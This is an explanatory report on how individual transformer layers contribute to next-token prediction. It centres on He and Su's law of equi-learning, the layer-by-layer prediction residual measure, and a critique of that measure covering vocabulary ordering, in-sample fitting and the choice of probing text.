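# Do all layers of a language model contribute equally to next-token prediction?

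## Layers, hidden states and what "contribution" can mean

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most current models compute these probabilities by passing one vector per token through a stack of layers that share a design but have different weights. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers.

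How much each layer contributes to next-token prediction matters to anyone who wants to shrink a model, deepen it or explain its output. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) proposes the law of equi-learning, under which every layer improves next-token prediction by about the same factor. Other researchers describe the layers' contributions quite differently. To tell whether these accounts conflict, we need to know what each study measured, because "contribution" has at least four meanings in this literature.

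### From a sentence to a prediction

He and Su use the sentence "We love Physics." as an example. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits it into four tokens: "We", "love", "Physics" and the full stop. Each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary has an integer called a token index. The model uses it to look up the token's embedding, which is a row in a table of vectors. The index only identifies the row, so token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000 any more than it resembles token 90,000.

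At the position of "love", the model should predict "Physics". The embedding h₀ at this position is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). Each layer turns the list into a new one of the same length, and the list after a given layer is the hidden state for that position. A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, mixes in information from the hidden states at the current and earlier positions, so information about "We" can reach the position of "love". Attention can't use later positions, so the hidden state used to predict "Physics" can't draw on "Physics" itself. The second part, a feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

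Neither part replaces the hidden state; each adds its output to it. In the common design, pre-layer normalization or pre-LN, layer l does the following:

aₗ = Attention(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

mₗ = FeedForward(Norm(hₗ₋₁ + aₗ))

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Norm stands for normalization, which brings a vector to a standard scale. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models use the simpler RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

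The original transformer normalized the sum after each addition. Pre-LN moves this step to the input of each part, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out, and the sum itself then travels upward unscaled. Written out in full, the hidden state after layer l is just

hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe layers as reading from it and writing to it. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Because each layer adds to the sum, its length tends to grow with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason for normalizing.

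After the last layer the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the output matrix. This yields one score per vocabulary token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training then compares the result with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss at this position is −ln p("Physics"). If the model gave "Physics" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Training averages this loss over many positions and adjusts the weights to lower the average.

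### Progress at an intermediate layer

The loss is computed from the hidden state after the last layer, so earlier hidden states affect it only through that final state. Training changes every layer's weights because every layer affects the final state, but the objective sets no target for the hidden state after, for example, layer 7. That state can be any vector, provided the layers above it can turn it into a good final one. Alain and Bengio (2016) made this point about image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They noted that the loss applies directly only to the last layer, and that if a simple classifier can already predict the answer from an earlier layer, that is a by-product.

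So a model has no built-in score for how far its prediction has progressed by layer 7. Researchers need a separate method to measure this, and they use four kinds.

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe. The researcher freezes the model, runs many texts through it, collects the hidden states after one layer and trains a separate linear model to predict some quantity from them, here the next token or a number that stands for it. Repeating this at every layer gives an error for each one. In this section, layer l's probe gain means the fall in error from layer l−1 to layer l. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a machine without affecting how it runs.

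A probe's score can rise from one layer to the next for two reasons. Attention may have brought information into a position from earlier ones, or information already there may have become easier for a linear model to extract. A layer never adds to the information about the input that the hidden states at all positions jointly contain, because no step of a computation can create such information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that the score depends on the model, the probe and the probing data, and that a successful probe does not show whether the model itself uses what the probe found.

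A second approach, which the blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced as the "logit lens", requires no additional training. It applies the model's own final normalization and output matrix to the hidden state after layer l, skipping the remaining layers, to get a prediction. A layer's decoding gain is the fall in cross-entropy loss from the prediction decoded before it to the one decoded after it. This can differ sharply from the probe gain, because a probe can read the answer from any direction in the vector space, whereas the output matrix reads only the directions the last layer normally uses. A bad decoded prediction therefore does not show that the answer is missing, as *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) notes. The answer may be in a form that later layers still have to convert.

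In a pre-LN model, each layer adds its output to the hidden state. If we hold the scale of the final normalization fixed, the logits are therefore exactly the sum of one term per layer and one for the embedding. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this decomposition. A layer's term covers only its direct effect on the logits. Its indirect effect, through later layers that use its output, is counted in those layers' terms.

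Removal catches those indirect effects. The researcher skips layer l by setting hₗ equal to hₗ₋₁, lets all later layers run on the altered hidden state, and records the rise in loss:

removal damage = loss without layer l − loss of the full model

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity necessity and distinguishes it from plasticity, the amount a layer's weights change when the model is trained further on a new task. Plasticity describes later learning, not how the existing model predicts. Removal is also an imperfect measure, because it gives the later layers inputs unlike any they met in training. The rise in loss therefore combines the effect of losing the removed layer's work with the errors that these unfamiliar inputs cause in later layers.

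The measure that takes the least compute is how much a layer changes the hidden state. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) define a layer's contribution to the residual stream as hₗ − hₗ₋₁, which equals aₗ + mₗ, and divide its length by the length of hₗ₋₁ to get a relative update size. A common alternative scores the layer as one minus the cosine similarity between the two hidden states, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores zero. Neither version uses the correct next token, so neither shows whether the change improved the prediction.

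### A three-layer example

A made-up model shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose "love" is followed equally often by "Physics" and "poetry", and an earlier word determines which. The model's hidden state has three numbers, and there is no normalization, to keep the arithmetic short. The embedding at the position of "love" is (0, 1, 0) in both cases.

Layer 1 uses attention to get information from the earlier word, then adds 0.1 to the first number if "Physics" comes next and subtracts 0.1 if "poetry" does. Layer 2 adds 5 to the second number regardless of the text. Layer 3 multiplies the first number by 30 and adds the result to the third. The output matrix uses only the third number, which is the logit of "Physics" minus the logit of "poetry". When "Physics" comes next, the hidden state goes from (0, 1, 0) to (0.1, 1, 0), then (0.1, 6, 0), and finally (0.1, 6, 3).

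Decoding after layer 1 or layer 2 gives the correct word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Decoding after layer 3 raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05. The four measures give the following results.

| Layer | Probe gain (share of variance newly explained) | Decoding gain (fall in loss) | Removal damage (rise in loss) | Update size (length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
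| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3 |

Layer 1 ranks first by probe gain and last by update size. Layer 2 makes the largest update but does not improve the prediction. When update size is measured by angle instead, layer 2 drops from first to last, because it mostly lengthens the hidden state along its existing direction.

The entries in the removal column add up to 1.28, twice the 0.64 by which the whole stack improves on an even bet. The improvement requires both layer 1 and layer 3, so removing either one loses all of it. A layer's "share" of the improvement has a clear meaning for decoding gains, because they always sum to the total, but not for removal damages, which need not sum to any particular amount.

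*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this result does not depend on the example's small size. For any set of distinct labelled inputs, one can construct a transformer that classifies all of them correctly, but classifies none correctly once the layer that changes the hidden state's angle least is removed. As in the example, later layers amplify that layer's slight change. The proof does not show how often trained models behave this way.

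### Equal amounts, equal factors, and extra layers

"Equally" is ambiguous too. Suppose some measure of error starts at 100. If each layer removes the same amount, 10 points, the error goes 100, 90, 80. If each layer multiplies the error by the same factor, 0.9, it goes 100, 90, 81. The two series are close at first, but after ten layers the first is at zero and the second is at 35. In the second series, each layer removes fewer points than the one before, and the first five layers remove 41 of the 65 points. Early layers in that series contribute more if we count points, but all its layers contribute equally if we measure the error on a logarithmic scale, where it falls in a straight line.

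The choice of units can even affect which description fits. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. If the loss falls by equal amounts, from 3.0 to 2.9 to 2.8, perplexity falls from 20.1 to 18.2 to 16.4, which is the same factor each time but not the same amount. A claim that layers contribute equally therefore has to include the quantity and the scale on which it holds.

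All four measures describe layers inside one trained model. They don't show whether training with one more layer would help, because a model trained at another depth ends up with different weights throughout. In the example, removing layer 3 from the trained model wipes out the whole improvement, but training with a third layer had no benefit. A one-layer model could reach the same loss of 0.05 if its attention learned to add 3 or −3 directly to the third number.

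## The claim that every layer improves prediction by the same factor

The law of equi-learning is the claim that each layer of a trained language model improves a probe's next-token predictions by the same factor. He and Su released it in August 2024 and revised the paper a year later. They used linear regression as the probe and applied it to existing language models.

### How the measurement works

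Suppose we want to know how far GPT-1, which has 12 layers, has got by layer 7. He and Su collect the hidden states after that layer, as with any linear probe, and pair each one with the token index of the next token. They then fit a linear regression to these pairs:

x̂ = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is a constant, and x̂ is the predicted index. Least squares chooses w and b to make the squared errors as small as possible in total. The prediction residual, or PR, compares that total with the squared errors from always guessing the average index x̄:

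PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

Both sums are taken over the tokens used to fit the regression. Their ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, or one minus R². A PR of 1 means that the hidden states don't help predict the index, and a PR of 0 means that the regression predicts every index exactly.

For example, if four next tokens have indices 100, 200, 300 and 400, their average is 250, and their squared distances from it add up to 50,000. If the regression predicts 110, 180, 320 and 390, its squared errors add up to 1,000, so PR is 1,000/50,000, or 0.02.

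He and Su fit a new regression for every layer, which gives one PR per layer. They leave out the embedding h₀ because it has no information about the surrounding text yet. The law of equi-learning is then

PRₗ ≈ ρˡ⁻¹ × PR₁

where ρ, the decay ratio, is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from model to model. Taking logarithms gives

log PRₗ ≈ log PR₁ + (l − 1) log ρ

This is a straight line in l, so each layer after the first should lower log PR by the same amount. To measure how closely the data fit a line, He and Su compute the Pearson correlation between log PR and the layer number, which is −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line.

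A token index is only an identifier, so it is an odd thing to predict. The line also becomes less clear if the researcher shuffles the vocabulary, skips a normalization step or picks an unsuitable text source.

### Results from 20 models

He and Su tested 20 open models, choosing the largest version of each that would run on two 48 GB graphics cards. Most are transformers, but RWKV and Mamba are not. They carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier positions.

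The text came from eight sources, including novels (BookCorpus), web pages (C4), Wikipedia and scientific papers (peS2o). He and Su drew 3,000 samples from BookCorpus, 200 from C4 and 100 from each of the other six. They cut samples off at 512 tokens, except in BookCorpus. For each model, they then chose a source where the correlation was at or near its strongest. The correlations below are from those sources.

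| Model | Parameters | Correlation, base model | Correlation, fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | −0.997 | |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | −0.994 | |
| Llama 1 | 13 billion | −0.994 | |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | −0.988 | −0.983 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | −0.993 | −0.992 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 7 billion | −0.988 | −0.991 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 7 billion | −0.989 | −0.988 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | −0.989 | −0.988 |
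| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | −0.994 | |
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | −0.993 | |
| phi-3-medium (two context lengths) | 14 billion | | −0.992 for both |
| RWKV | 14 billion | −0.991 | −0.991 |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | −0.997 | |

Developers trained the fine-tuned versions further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. This extra training made little difference to the correlation, which changed by at most 0.005 in the six families with both base and fine-tuned versions.

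These correlations show that PR falls steadily with depth in all 20 models. They are weaker evidence that the layers contribute equally, because a correlation can be close to −1 even when the line has a clear bend. If every layer in the upper half of a model lowered log PR by twice as much as every layer in the lower half, the correlation would still be about −0.986, which is within the table's range. Even a correlation of −0.997 is compatible with the upper layers lowering log PR by about a third more than the lower ones. "Roughly equal" is a fair description of such a model, but the correlation alone can't establish much more than that.

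For GPT-1, He and Su report a decay ratio of about 0.993, so each layer removes about 0.7% of the PR left by the previous one. After the 11 steps from layer 1 to layer 12, PR is about 93% of its first-layer value (0.993¹¹ ≈ 0.926).

The fall is so small that GPT-1's results would fit a law of equal amounts just as well as a law of equal factors. A straight line from 1 to 0.926 nearly matches a curve that falls by the same factor at each step between the same endpoints. They are furthest apart near the middle, where the line is at 0.963 and the curve is at 0.962.

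### When the pattern appears in training

An untrained model does not follow the law. He and Su studied snapshots of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that its developers had released from throughout training. At step 0, when the weights are still random, PR can rise from lower to higher layers. The falling line is visible by around step 8,000 of 143,000, when the model has trained on about 16 billion tokens. The decay ratio then keeps falling until training converges, so each layer's improvement grows, and the line stays roughly straight.

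The training objective sets no targets for intermediate layers, so a few layers could in principle produce nearly all of the improvement in prediction. He and Su therefore find the even split surprising.

They also studied the effect of scarce training text, using 2.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 models that other researchers had released. One set of models had trained on the same 4 billion tokens for different numbers of passes, and the pattern appeared after enough passes. Another set had processed 55 billion tokens in total, but with different amounts of repetition. Ten passes over the data, for example, would mean only 5.5 billion distinct tokens. In this set, the pattern appeared unless the data was repeated too many times. He and Su conclude that the law holds only when a model trains on enough tokens in total and enough of them are distinct.

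The quality of the training text also seems to matter. GPT-2 models trained on OSCAR, a collection of web text, gave noisier lines than the same models trained on C4 when both were probed with the same text. He and Su think this is because OSCAR was deduplicated less strictly. That is plausible, but the two collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplication.

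### What He and Su infer

He and Su conclude that every layer deserves equal weight in an explanation of how a model forms its predictions. They contrast this with earlier work that credits particular layers with most of the learning. They also state that at the middle layer, a model has reached exactly half of its overall capability to predict the next token.

The midpoint claim follows from the law if "capability" means the fall in log PR after layer 1. Using the logarithm makes little difference in GPT-1, where PR has fallen by 3.8% halfway between the first and last layers, out of a total of 7.4%. But the law starts from PR₁, so the total being halved excludes whatever layer 1 achieves.

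That missing part may be large. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a learned linear map to each layer and measures how highly the map ranks the token the model finally predicts. In 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, the map at layer 1 already ranks that token first among around 100,000 in the vocabulary about 20% of the time. The study also tracks which directions in the residual stream hold the predictive information. Its measure of similarity across depth rises, levels off and then falls, which the study treats as three phases. The study does not compute PR, so it is not a replication of the law. The two findings are compatible, since PR could fall evenly while the information moves between directions unevenly.

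He and Su also ran their regression with other targets. They used the hidden state at each position in four models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 Instruct, the chat version of RWKV, and Mamba) to predict the previous token, the current token, and the token two places ahead. PR rose with depth for the previous and current tokens and fell for the next token and the one after it. They describe this as the model discarding old information while it improves its predictions. But the regression can only show that the old tokens' indices become harder to read linearly, and a later layer could still hold that information in another form.

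He and Su also make several practical suggestions, which they do not test. Developers might set different learning rates for different layers so that a model reaches the even pattern sooner, or try to preserve the pattern when they prune or fine-tune a model. People who interpret models might look at all layers together instead of picking out a few.

### The earlier law for image classifiers

The idea came from work on much simpler networks. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, studied networks that sort images into classes, such as shirts and shoes. A good classifier should bring images of the same class close together and move different classes apart. Their measure of this, separation fuzziness, is

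D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

S_w measures how far points scatter around the mean of their own class, and S_b measures how far the class means scatter around the overall mean. The ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Multiplying by it takes the place of dividing by S_b, which usually has no ordinary inverse. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. When each image is represented by a single number, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, so a lower D means the classes are better separated.

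He and Su found that

Dₗ ≈ ρˡ × D₀

where D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw images. They called this the law of equi-separation. In plain feedforward networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on pictures of clothing with three different training methods, the correlations between log D and layer number ran from −0.997 to −1.000. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, and in residual networks when they measured D after each block.

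The improvement per layer is far larger here than in GPT-1. One 20-layer classifier had a decay ratio of 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended near 2% of its starting value. At GPT-1's ratio of 0.993, PR would take 99 layers to halve. D and PR are different quantities, so the lower ratio doesn't mean the classifier's layers are better. But the classifier's straight line spans a much wider range, which makes it a stricter test of the equal-factor claim.

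Training followed a similar course to Pythia's. Fuzziness could rise with depth in an untrained classifier. The lower layers then learned faster, and the upper layers caught up later. In one 20-layer network, the law began to emerge after 100 passes through the training images and became clearer up to 600 passes.

Adding layers did not always help, even though each layer in a network reduced fuzziness by the same factor. On the clothing images, 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than 8-layer ones, because the decay ratio can get worse as a network gets deeper. Separation was best with 6 layers for handwritten digits, 10 for clothing and 12 for small colour photographs.

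When He and Su applied separation fuzziness to language models, treating each next token as a class, the measure fell with depth but the equal-factor pattern was not clear. They suggest this is because a language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden state has entries, which leaves too many classes to separate neatly, and because very similar or even identical contexts can precede different tokens, so no layer could fully separate them. The law for language models therefore depends on using PR instead of fuzziness as the measure.

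### Why layers might share the work

There are two main attempts to explain the classifier law. One of them studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix:

f(x) = W_L … W₂ W₁ x

The matrices could be multiplied together into one, so depth does not let the network compute anything new, but mathematicians can follow exactly what happens at each layer. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that a separation measure declines from layer to layer when the classes are equal in size and the data matrix is square and orthogonal. The condition on the data matrix is very strict because it requires exactly as many training examples as input dimensions, and every example must be at right angles to every other.

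Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) relax this in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*. The examples need only be nearly at right angles to each other, though each must still have more dimensions than there are examples. The paper also assumes that training has found weights that are as small as possible, nearly balanced between layers and close to low rank.

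The constant factor is easiest to explain when the balance is exact, because every layer then scales vectors by the same set of amounts. It stretches the few directions that carry the differences between classes and shrinks the rest. If each layer multiplies the class directions by 1.5 and the others by 0.3, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is multiplied by (0.3/1.5)², or 0.04, at every layer.

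Wang and colleagues prove that their measure of within-class spread shrinks geometrically in this way. They also prove that a measure of the angles between class means grows by roughly the same amount at each layer. So the same layers contribute equal factors by the first measure and roughly equal amounts by the second.

Real networks are not linear, and Wang and colleagues defend the simplification with an experiment. They trained two networks on colour photographs, an 8-layer nonlinear network and a hybrid with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. In both, the early layers made the classes linearly separable and the later layers compressed each class. The linear layers had much the same effect as the nonlinear layers they replaced. This supports using the theory for later layers, but it also suggests that the early layers do something different, which the theorem does not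 cover.

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) offer the other explanation in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, where they call the even split "brittle", meaning that it can easily fail. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits while varying how nonlinear the layers were and how noisy the training was. The noise came from corrupted data, higher learning rates, smaller batches, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the later layers contributed most to separating the digits. Adding noise made the layers' contributions more equal, and adding still more shifted the separation towards the early layers. A network with seven hidden layers could show all three patterns, depending only on the training settings.

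They model this with a chain of blocks joined by springs. One end is fixed, and a force pulls the other end towards a target. The stretch of each spring represents how much one layer improves separation, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without friction, every spring stretches equally. Friction represents nonlinearity. It makes each block absorb some of the pull, so less reaches the springs further back. If μ is the friction and k the stiffness of the springs, each spring stretches by μ/k more than the one before it. For example, eight springs with a total stretch of 8, a stiffness of 1 and a friction of 0.2 stretch by 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.7. Without friction, each would stretch by 1.

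Noise acts like shaking the chain, which helps the blocks slip. Shi and colleagues assume that friction is stronger against backward movement than forward movement, because noise in a network builds up as signals pass from early layers to late ones. Under that assumption, increasing the shaking first makes the springs equal in length, then makes the early ones longer. An even split occurs when nonlinearity and noise balance.

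That balance point also tended to have the best accuracy on new images. In a convolutional network whose later layers contributed too much, more noise in training made the layers' contributions more even and raised accuracy. This may help explain why layers contribute equally in so many published networks, since researchers generally keep the settings that work well. In the University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks*, Dokmanić similarly says that layers in a network that performs well usually contribute equally, but that sometimes most of the contribution comes from the deeper or shallower ones.

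He and Su think neither account explains language models yet. Deep linear networks lack nonlinearity, and the account based on them relies on data far simpler than text. They consider the spring model a heuristic because nobody has shown which parts of a network correspond to friction or elastic energy. It also doesn't account for the differences between simple classifiers and language models. Shi and colleagues limit their own theory to networks whose inner layers are alike, whereas a transformer layer combines attention with a feed-forward part.

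The spring model has one link to PR. Shi and colleagues repeated their analysis on regression tasks, scoring each layer by the error of the best linear regression on its output. He and Su note that this score is close to their measure and that it gave similar patterns, with the improvement concentrated in early layers, spread evenly, or concentrated in late layers. But those were small networks predicting quantities with a meaningful numerical scale. A theory of equi-learning would also have to explain why the even pattern appears when the target is a token's position in a vocabulary list.

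## What the prediction residual measures

He and Su found that PR falls fairly evenly with depth. To conclude that prediction itself improves evenly, we also have to accept that PR tracks prediction, that the regression's fit reflects what the model has learned, that the choice of text matters little, and that a correlation near −1 means equal steps. They answer some of the doubts about these premises and don't discuss others. The calculations below are this report's own and apply standard statistical formulas to He and Su's published figures.

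### An integer as the target

A model's predictions don't depend on the order in which its vocabulary lists the tokens. If we swap the indices of "Physics" and "poetry", along with the two tokens' rows in the embedding table and the output matrix, the model gives every text the same probabilities, so its loss stays the same. Its PR changes because the regression has different numbers to predict.

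PR also weighs mistakes by the distance between token indices, which doesn't affect the cross-entropy loss. Suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next, and one more layer determines which it will be. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0 whichever two tokens they are. If their indices are 5,000 and 5,002, the best guess before that layer was 5,001, and the squared error falls by 1. If the indices are 300 and 40,000, the best guess was 20,150, and the squared error falls by about 394 million. PR would barely reflect the first improvement, even though both reduce the loss by the same amount.

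The regression also uses a single row of weights for all tokens, whereas the output matrix that GPT-2 XL applies to a hidden state has a separate row for each of 50,257 tokens. A layer can therefore improve the scores of thousands of tokens without moving the hidden state along the one direction that the regression uses.

Still, token indices aren't random. Most language models get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. The algorithm repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text into a new token, which gets the next free index, until the vocabulary is full. Common strings tend to merge early, so they get low indices. In GPT-2, single bytes have indices 0 to 255, "the" with a space before it has index 262, and most tokens near 50,000 are rare.

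The order of token indices only partly follows frequency. GPT-2's token "he" without a leading space has index 258 because those two letters are so common inside "the". The tokenizer seldom uses this token, though, because "the" and "he" with their leading spaces are whole tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer puts most single characters at the end of its list of 32,000 tokens, so the full stop and the comma have indices just below 29,900, although few tokens are more common.

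A regression can therefore lower PR a good deal by detecting only what kind of token comes next. In GPT-2, it helps to know whether that token is common or rare, and researchers also tend to get common tokens when they decode a model's early layers. In Llama 2, it helps to know whether the next token is punctuation. As an invented example, suppose one token in ten is a comma or full stop with an index of 29,890, and the indices of the others average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 7,000. Knowing only whether punctuation comes next would then explain 56% of the variance in the index.

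He and Su tested whether vocabulary order matters by shuffling it in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 Instruct, the chat version of RWKV, and Mamba. PR still fell with depth, but the decline was much less clearly linear. The size of the effect varied between models. In the plots in the 2024 version of their paper, GPT-2 XL's PR falls from roughly 0.88 to 0.81 with the original order and from 0.87 to 0.79 with the shuffled one. Mamba's falls from about 0.83 to 0.76 with the original order and from 0.91 to 0.87 with the shuffled one.

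It makes sense that some decline survives the shuffle, because a few tokens make up much of any English text and each still has its own number. If the hidden states make "the" easier to predict, they also make its new number easier to predict. How closely the decline follows a line could then depend on which numbers the most common tokens get, so it would be worth repeating the test with many different shuffles. He and Su report no correlations for the shuffled runs.

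Separation fuzziness, the measure behind the law for image classifiers, provides a second check because it doesn't depend on how the tokens are numbered. It also fell with depth in these four models without following a clear line. Even if He and Su are right that next tokens are hard to treat as classes, the law still lacks support from a measure that doesn't depend on the numbering.

In the revised paper, He and Su suggest that the law may appear with PR because token indices from byte pair encoding carry structural information that simple classification measures miss. They expect that the law could extend to other measures, but leave that to future work. Their suggestion would explain the shuffling result. It would also mean that the law depends on how the vocabulary is numbered, so it describes whatever that numbering encodes, such as frequency, and only indirectly the model's predictions.

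The suggestion would be fairly easy to test. One could replace each token's index with the logarithm of its frequency and see whether the line becomes straighter. One could also shuffle indices only among tokens of similar frequency. If the line remained after that shuffle but disappeared after a full one, frequency would be the likely source.

### A regression scored on its own data

As He and Su define it, PR compares a regression's predictions with the same tokens that the regression was fitted to. A regression with enough weights can fit anything, including noise. If there are n tokens and the hidden state has d entries, all of them random numbers unrelated to the text, the expected result is

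PR ≈ 1 − d/n

With n tokens, each of the regression's d weights explains on average about 1/n of the variance by chance, so together they explain about d/n. With 1,000 tokens, a regression on 100 random entries would seem to explain a tenth of the variance, and one on 999 random entries would fit every index perfectly.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 have hidden states with 5,120 entries. He and Su probed them with 100 samples from peS2o, each at most 512 tokens long, for a maximum of 51,200 tokens. A hidden state of pure noise would therefore score about 0.90, or lower if some samples were shorter. For models of the same width that they probed with C4, such as RWKV, the maximum is 102,400 tokens and the noise score is about 0.95 or lower. BookCorpus has no such maximum because He and Su didn't truncate its samples.

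These baselines don't account for the results. Llama 2's PR ends near 0.43, far below 0.90. Nor can they produce the slope, since d and n are the same at every layer. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, the standard correction for luck is

corrected PR = PR × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

This multiplies PR by the same number at every layer, so on a logarithmic scale the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. He and Su's snapshots of Pythia also provide a control. With random weights, the same kind of regression on hidden states of the same width showed no steady fall in PR from layer to layer, so the slope must come from training.

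Scoring on the same data used for fitting distorts comparisons between models of different widths. He and Su report that larger models within a family tend to have a lower PR at both the first and the last layer. The chat version of RWKV has hidden states of 2,048 entries at 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 at 14 billion. At 102,400 tokens, the correction factors imply that the larger model's PR would be about 3% lower even if both models predicted equally well, and the gap would be wider with fewer tokens. The ratio of last-layer to first-layer PR within one model is unaffected, because the same factor applies to both layers.

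Fitting the regression on one set of texts and scoring it on another would remove the problem, but He and Su do not report such a test. Their linear trends would probably still hold, and the levels of PR would be easier to compare.

Those levels would still depend on the tokenizer. Eleven of the 20 models (Llama 1, both versions of Llama 2, the six Mistral models and both versions of phi-3-medium) have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, with most single characters at the end. Their last-layer PR is between about 0.43 and 0.50 on He and Su's plots. The other nine models have larger vocabularies in different orders and end between about 0.66 and 0.81. Mistral 7B ends near 0.48 and Llama 3 8B near 0.75, but this can hardly mean that Mistral is so much better at predicting text. The two groups differ in more than their tokenizers, and He and Su tested them on different texts, but the very high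 indices of punctuation in the first group would produce a gap in this direction.

### The choice of text

The correlations in the main results come from texts that He and Su chose because the correlation was at or near its strongest. They also publish results for all eight text sources, so readers can see how much this choice matters. A selection follows.

| Model | Strongest correlation | Correlation on C4 | Weakest correlation |
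|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | −0.997 (BookCorpus) | −0.951 | −0.884 (RedPajama) |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.994 (BookCorpus) | −0.960 | −0.957 (OSCAR) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.988 (peS2o) | −0.985 | −0.913 (BookCorpus) |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.993 (BookCorpus) | −0.981 | −0.938 (peS2o) |
| Mistral v0.1, fine-tuned | −0.991 (C4) | −0.991 | −0.850 (BookCorpus) |
| phi-2 | −0.993 (BookCorpus) | −0.984 | −0.890 (peS2o) |
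| RWKV | −0.991 (C4) | −0.991 | −0.952 (RedPajama) |
| Mamba | −0.997 (BookCorpus) | −0.981 | −0.966 (RedPajama) |

Choosing the text for each model clearly makes the law appear to fit better. But using C4 for every model still gives correlations between −0.951 and −0.993, with 17 of the 20 at −0.981 or stronger. Of the correlations for all 160 combinations of model and text, 127 are −0.95 or stronger. The 20 models are not independent tests, though, because several are fine-tuned versions of others, and the base versions of Mistral v0.2 and v0.3 have identical correlations on all eight sources.

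He and Su think the law is clearest on high-quality text that resembles the model's training data. They call RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama 1's training data, unsuitable for the four models they plotted with it. This reasoning may be circular, because the main sign that a text is unsuitable is that the line is less clear on it.

Their explanation can be checked against models whose training text is known. Three of these models fit it. GPT-1 was trained on BookCorpus and has its strongest correlation there. GPT-2 was trained on WebText and has its second strongest correlation, −0.982, on OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText. Llama 1 reaches −0.993 on RedPajama. Mamba fits less well, because it was trained on the Pile but its correlation there, −0.981, is weaker than on five of the other seven sources. Resemblance to the training text seems to strengthen the correlation in some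 models, but it doesn't seem to be the only factor.

The tokenizer may also influence the correlation. On BookCorpus, the nine models with larger vocabularies all have correlations of −0.984 or stronger, while the eleven with vocabularies of about 32,000 range from −0.850 to −0.956. He and Su note that the best probing text changed from peS2o for Llama 1 and Llama 2 to BookCorpus for Llama 3, and they suggest that models trained on better data need better probing data. But Meta also changed the tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which increased the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to about 128,000 and changed how the tokens are numbered. Renumbering Llama 2's vocabulary by frequency and probing the model with BookCorpus again would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

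He and Su also tested GPT-1 on specialized text outside the eight sources, using 200 sentences from medical textbooks, 1,000 from a collection of legal tasks and 500 from speeches in the US Congress. The correlations were −0.990, −0.995 and −0.998. GPT-1 learned from novels, so these results support the law and are some evidence against the idea that the text has to resemble the training data.

### Normalizing before the regression

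He and Su also normalize the hidden states of most models before they fit the regression. In a pre-LN model, the hidden state after a layer is the running sum, which the model has not yet normalized. They use the model's own type of normalization, with the scale and shift at their starting values, and skip the last layer, whose output the model normalizes anyway. Without this step, the points scatter more around the line in the four models they examined.

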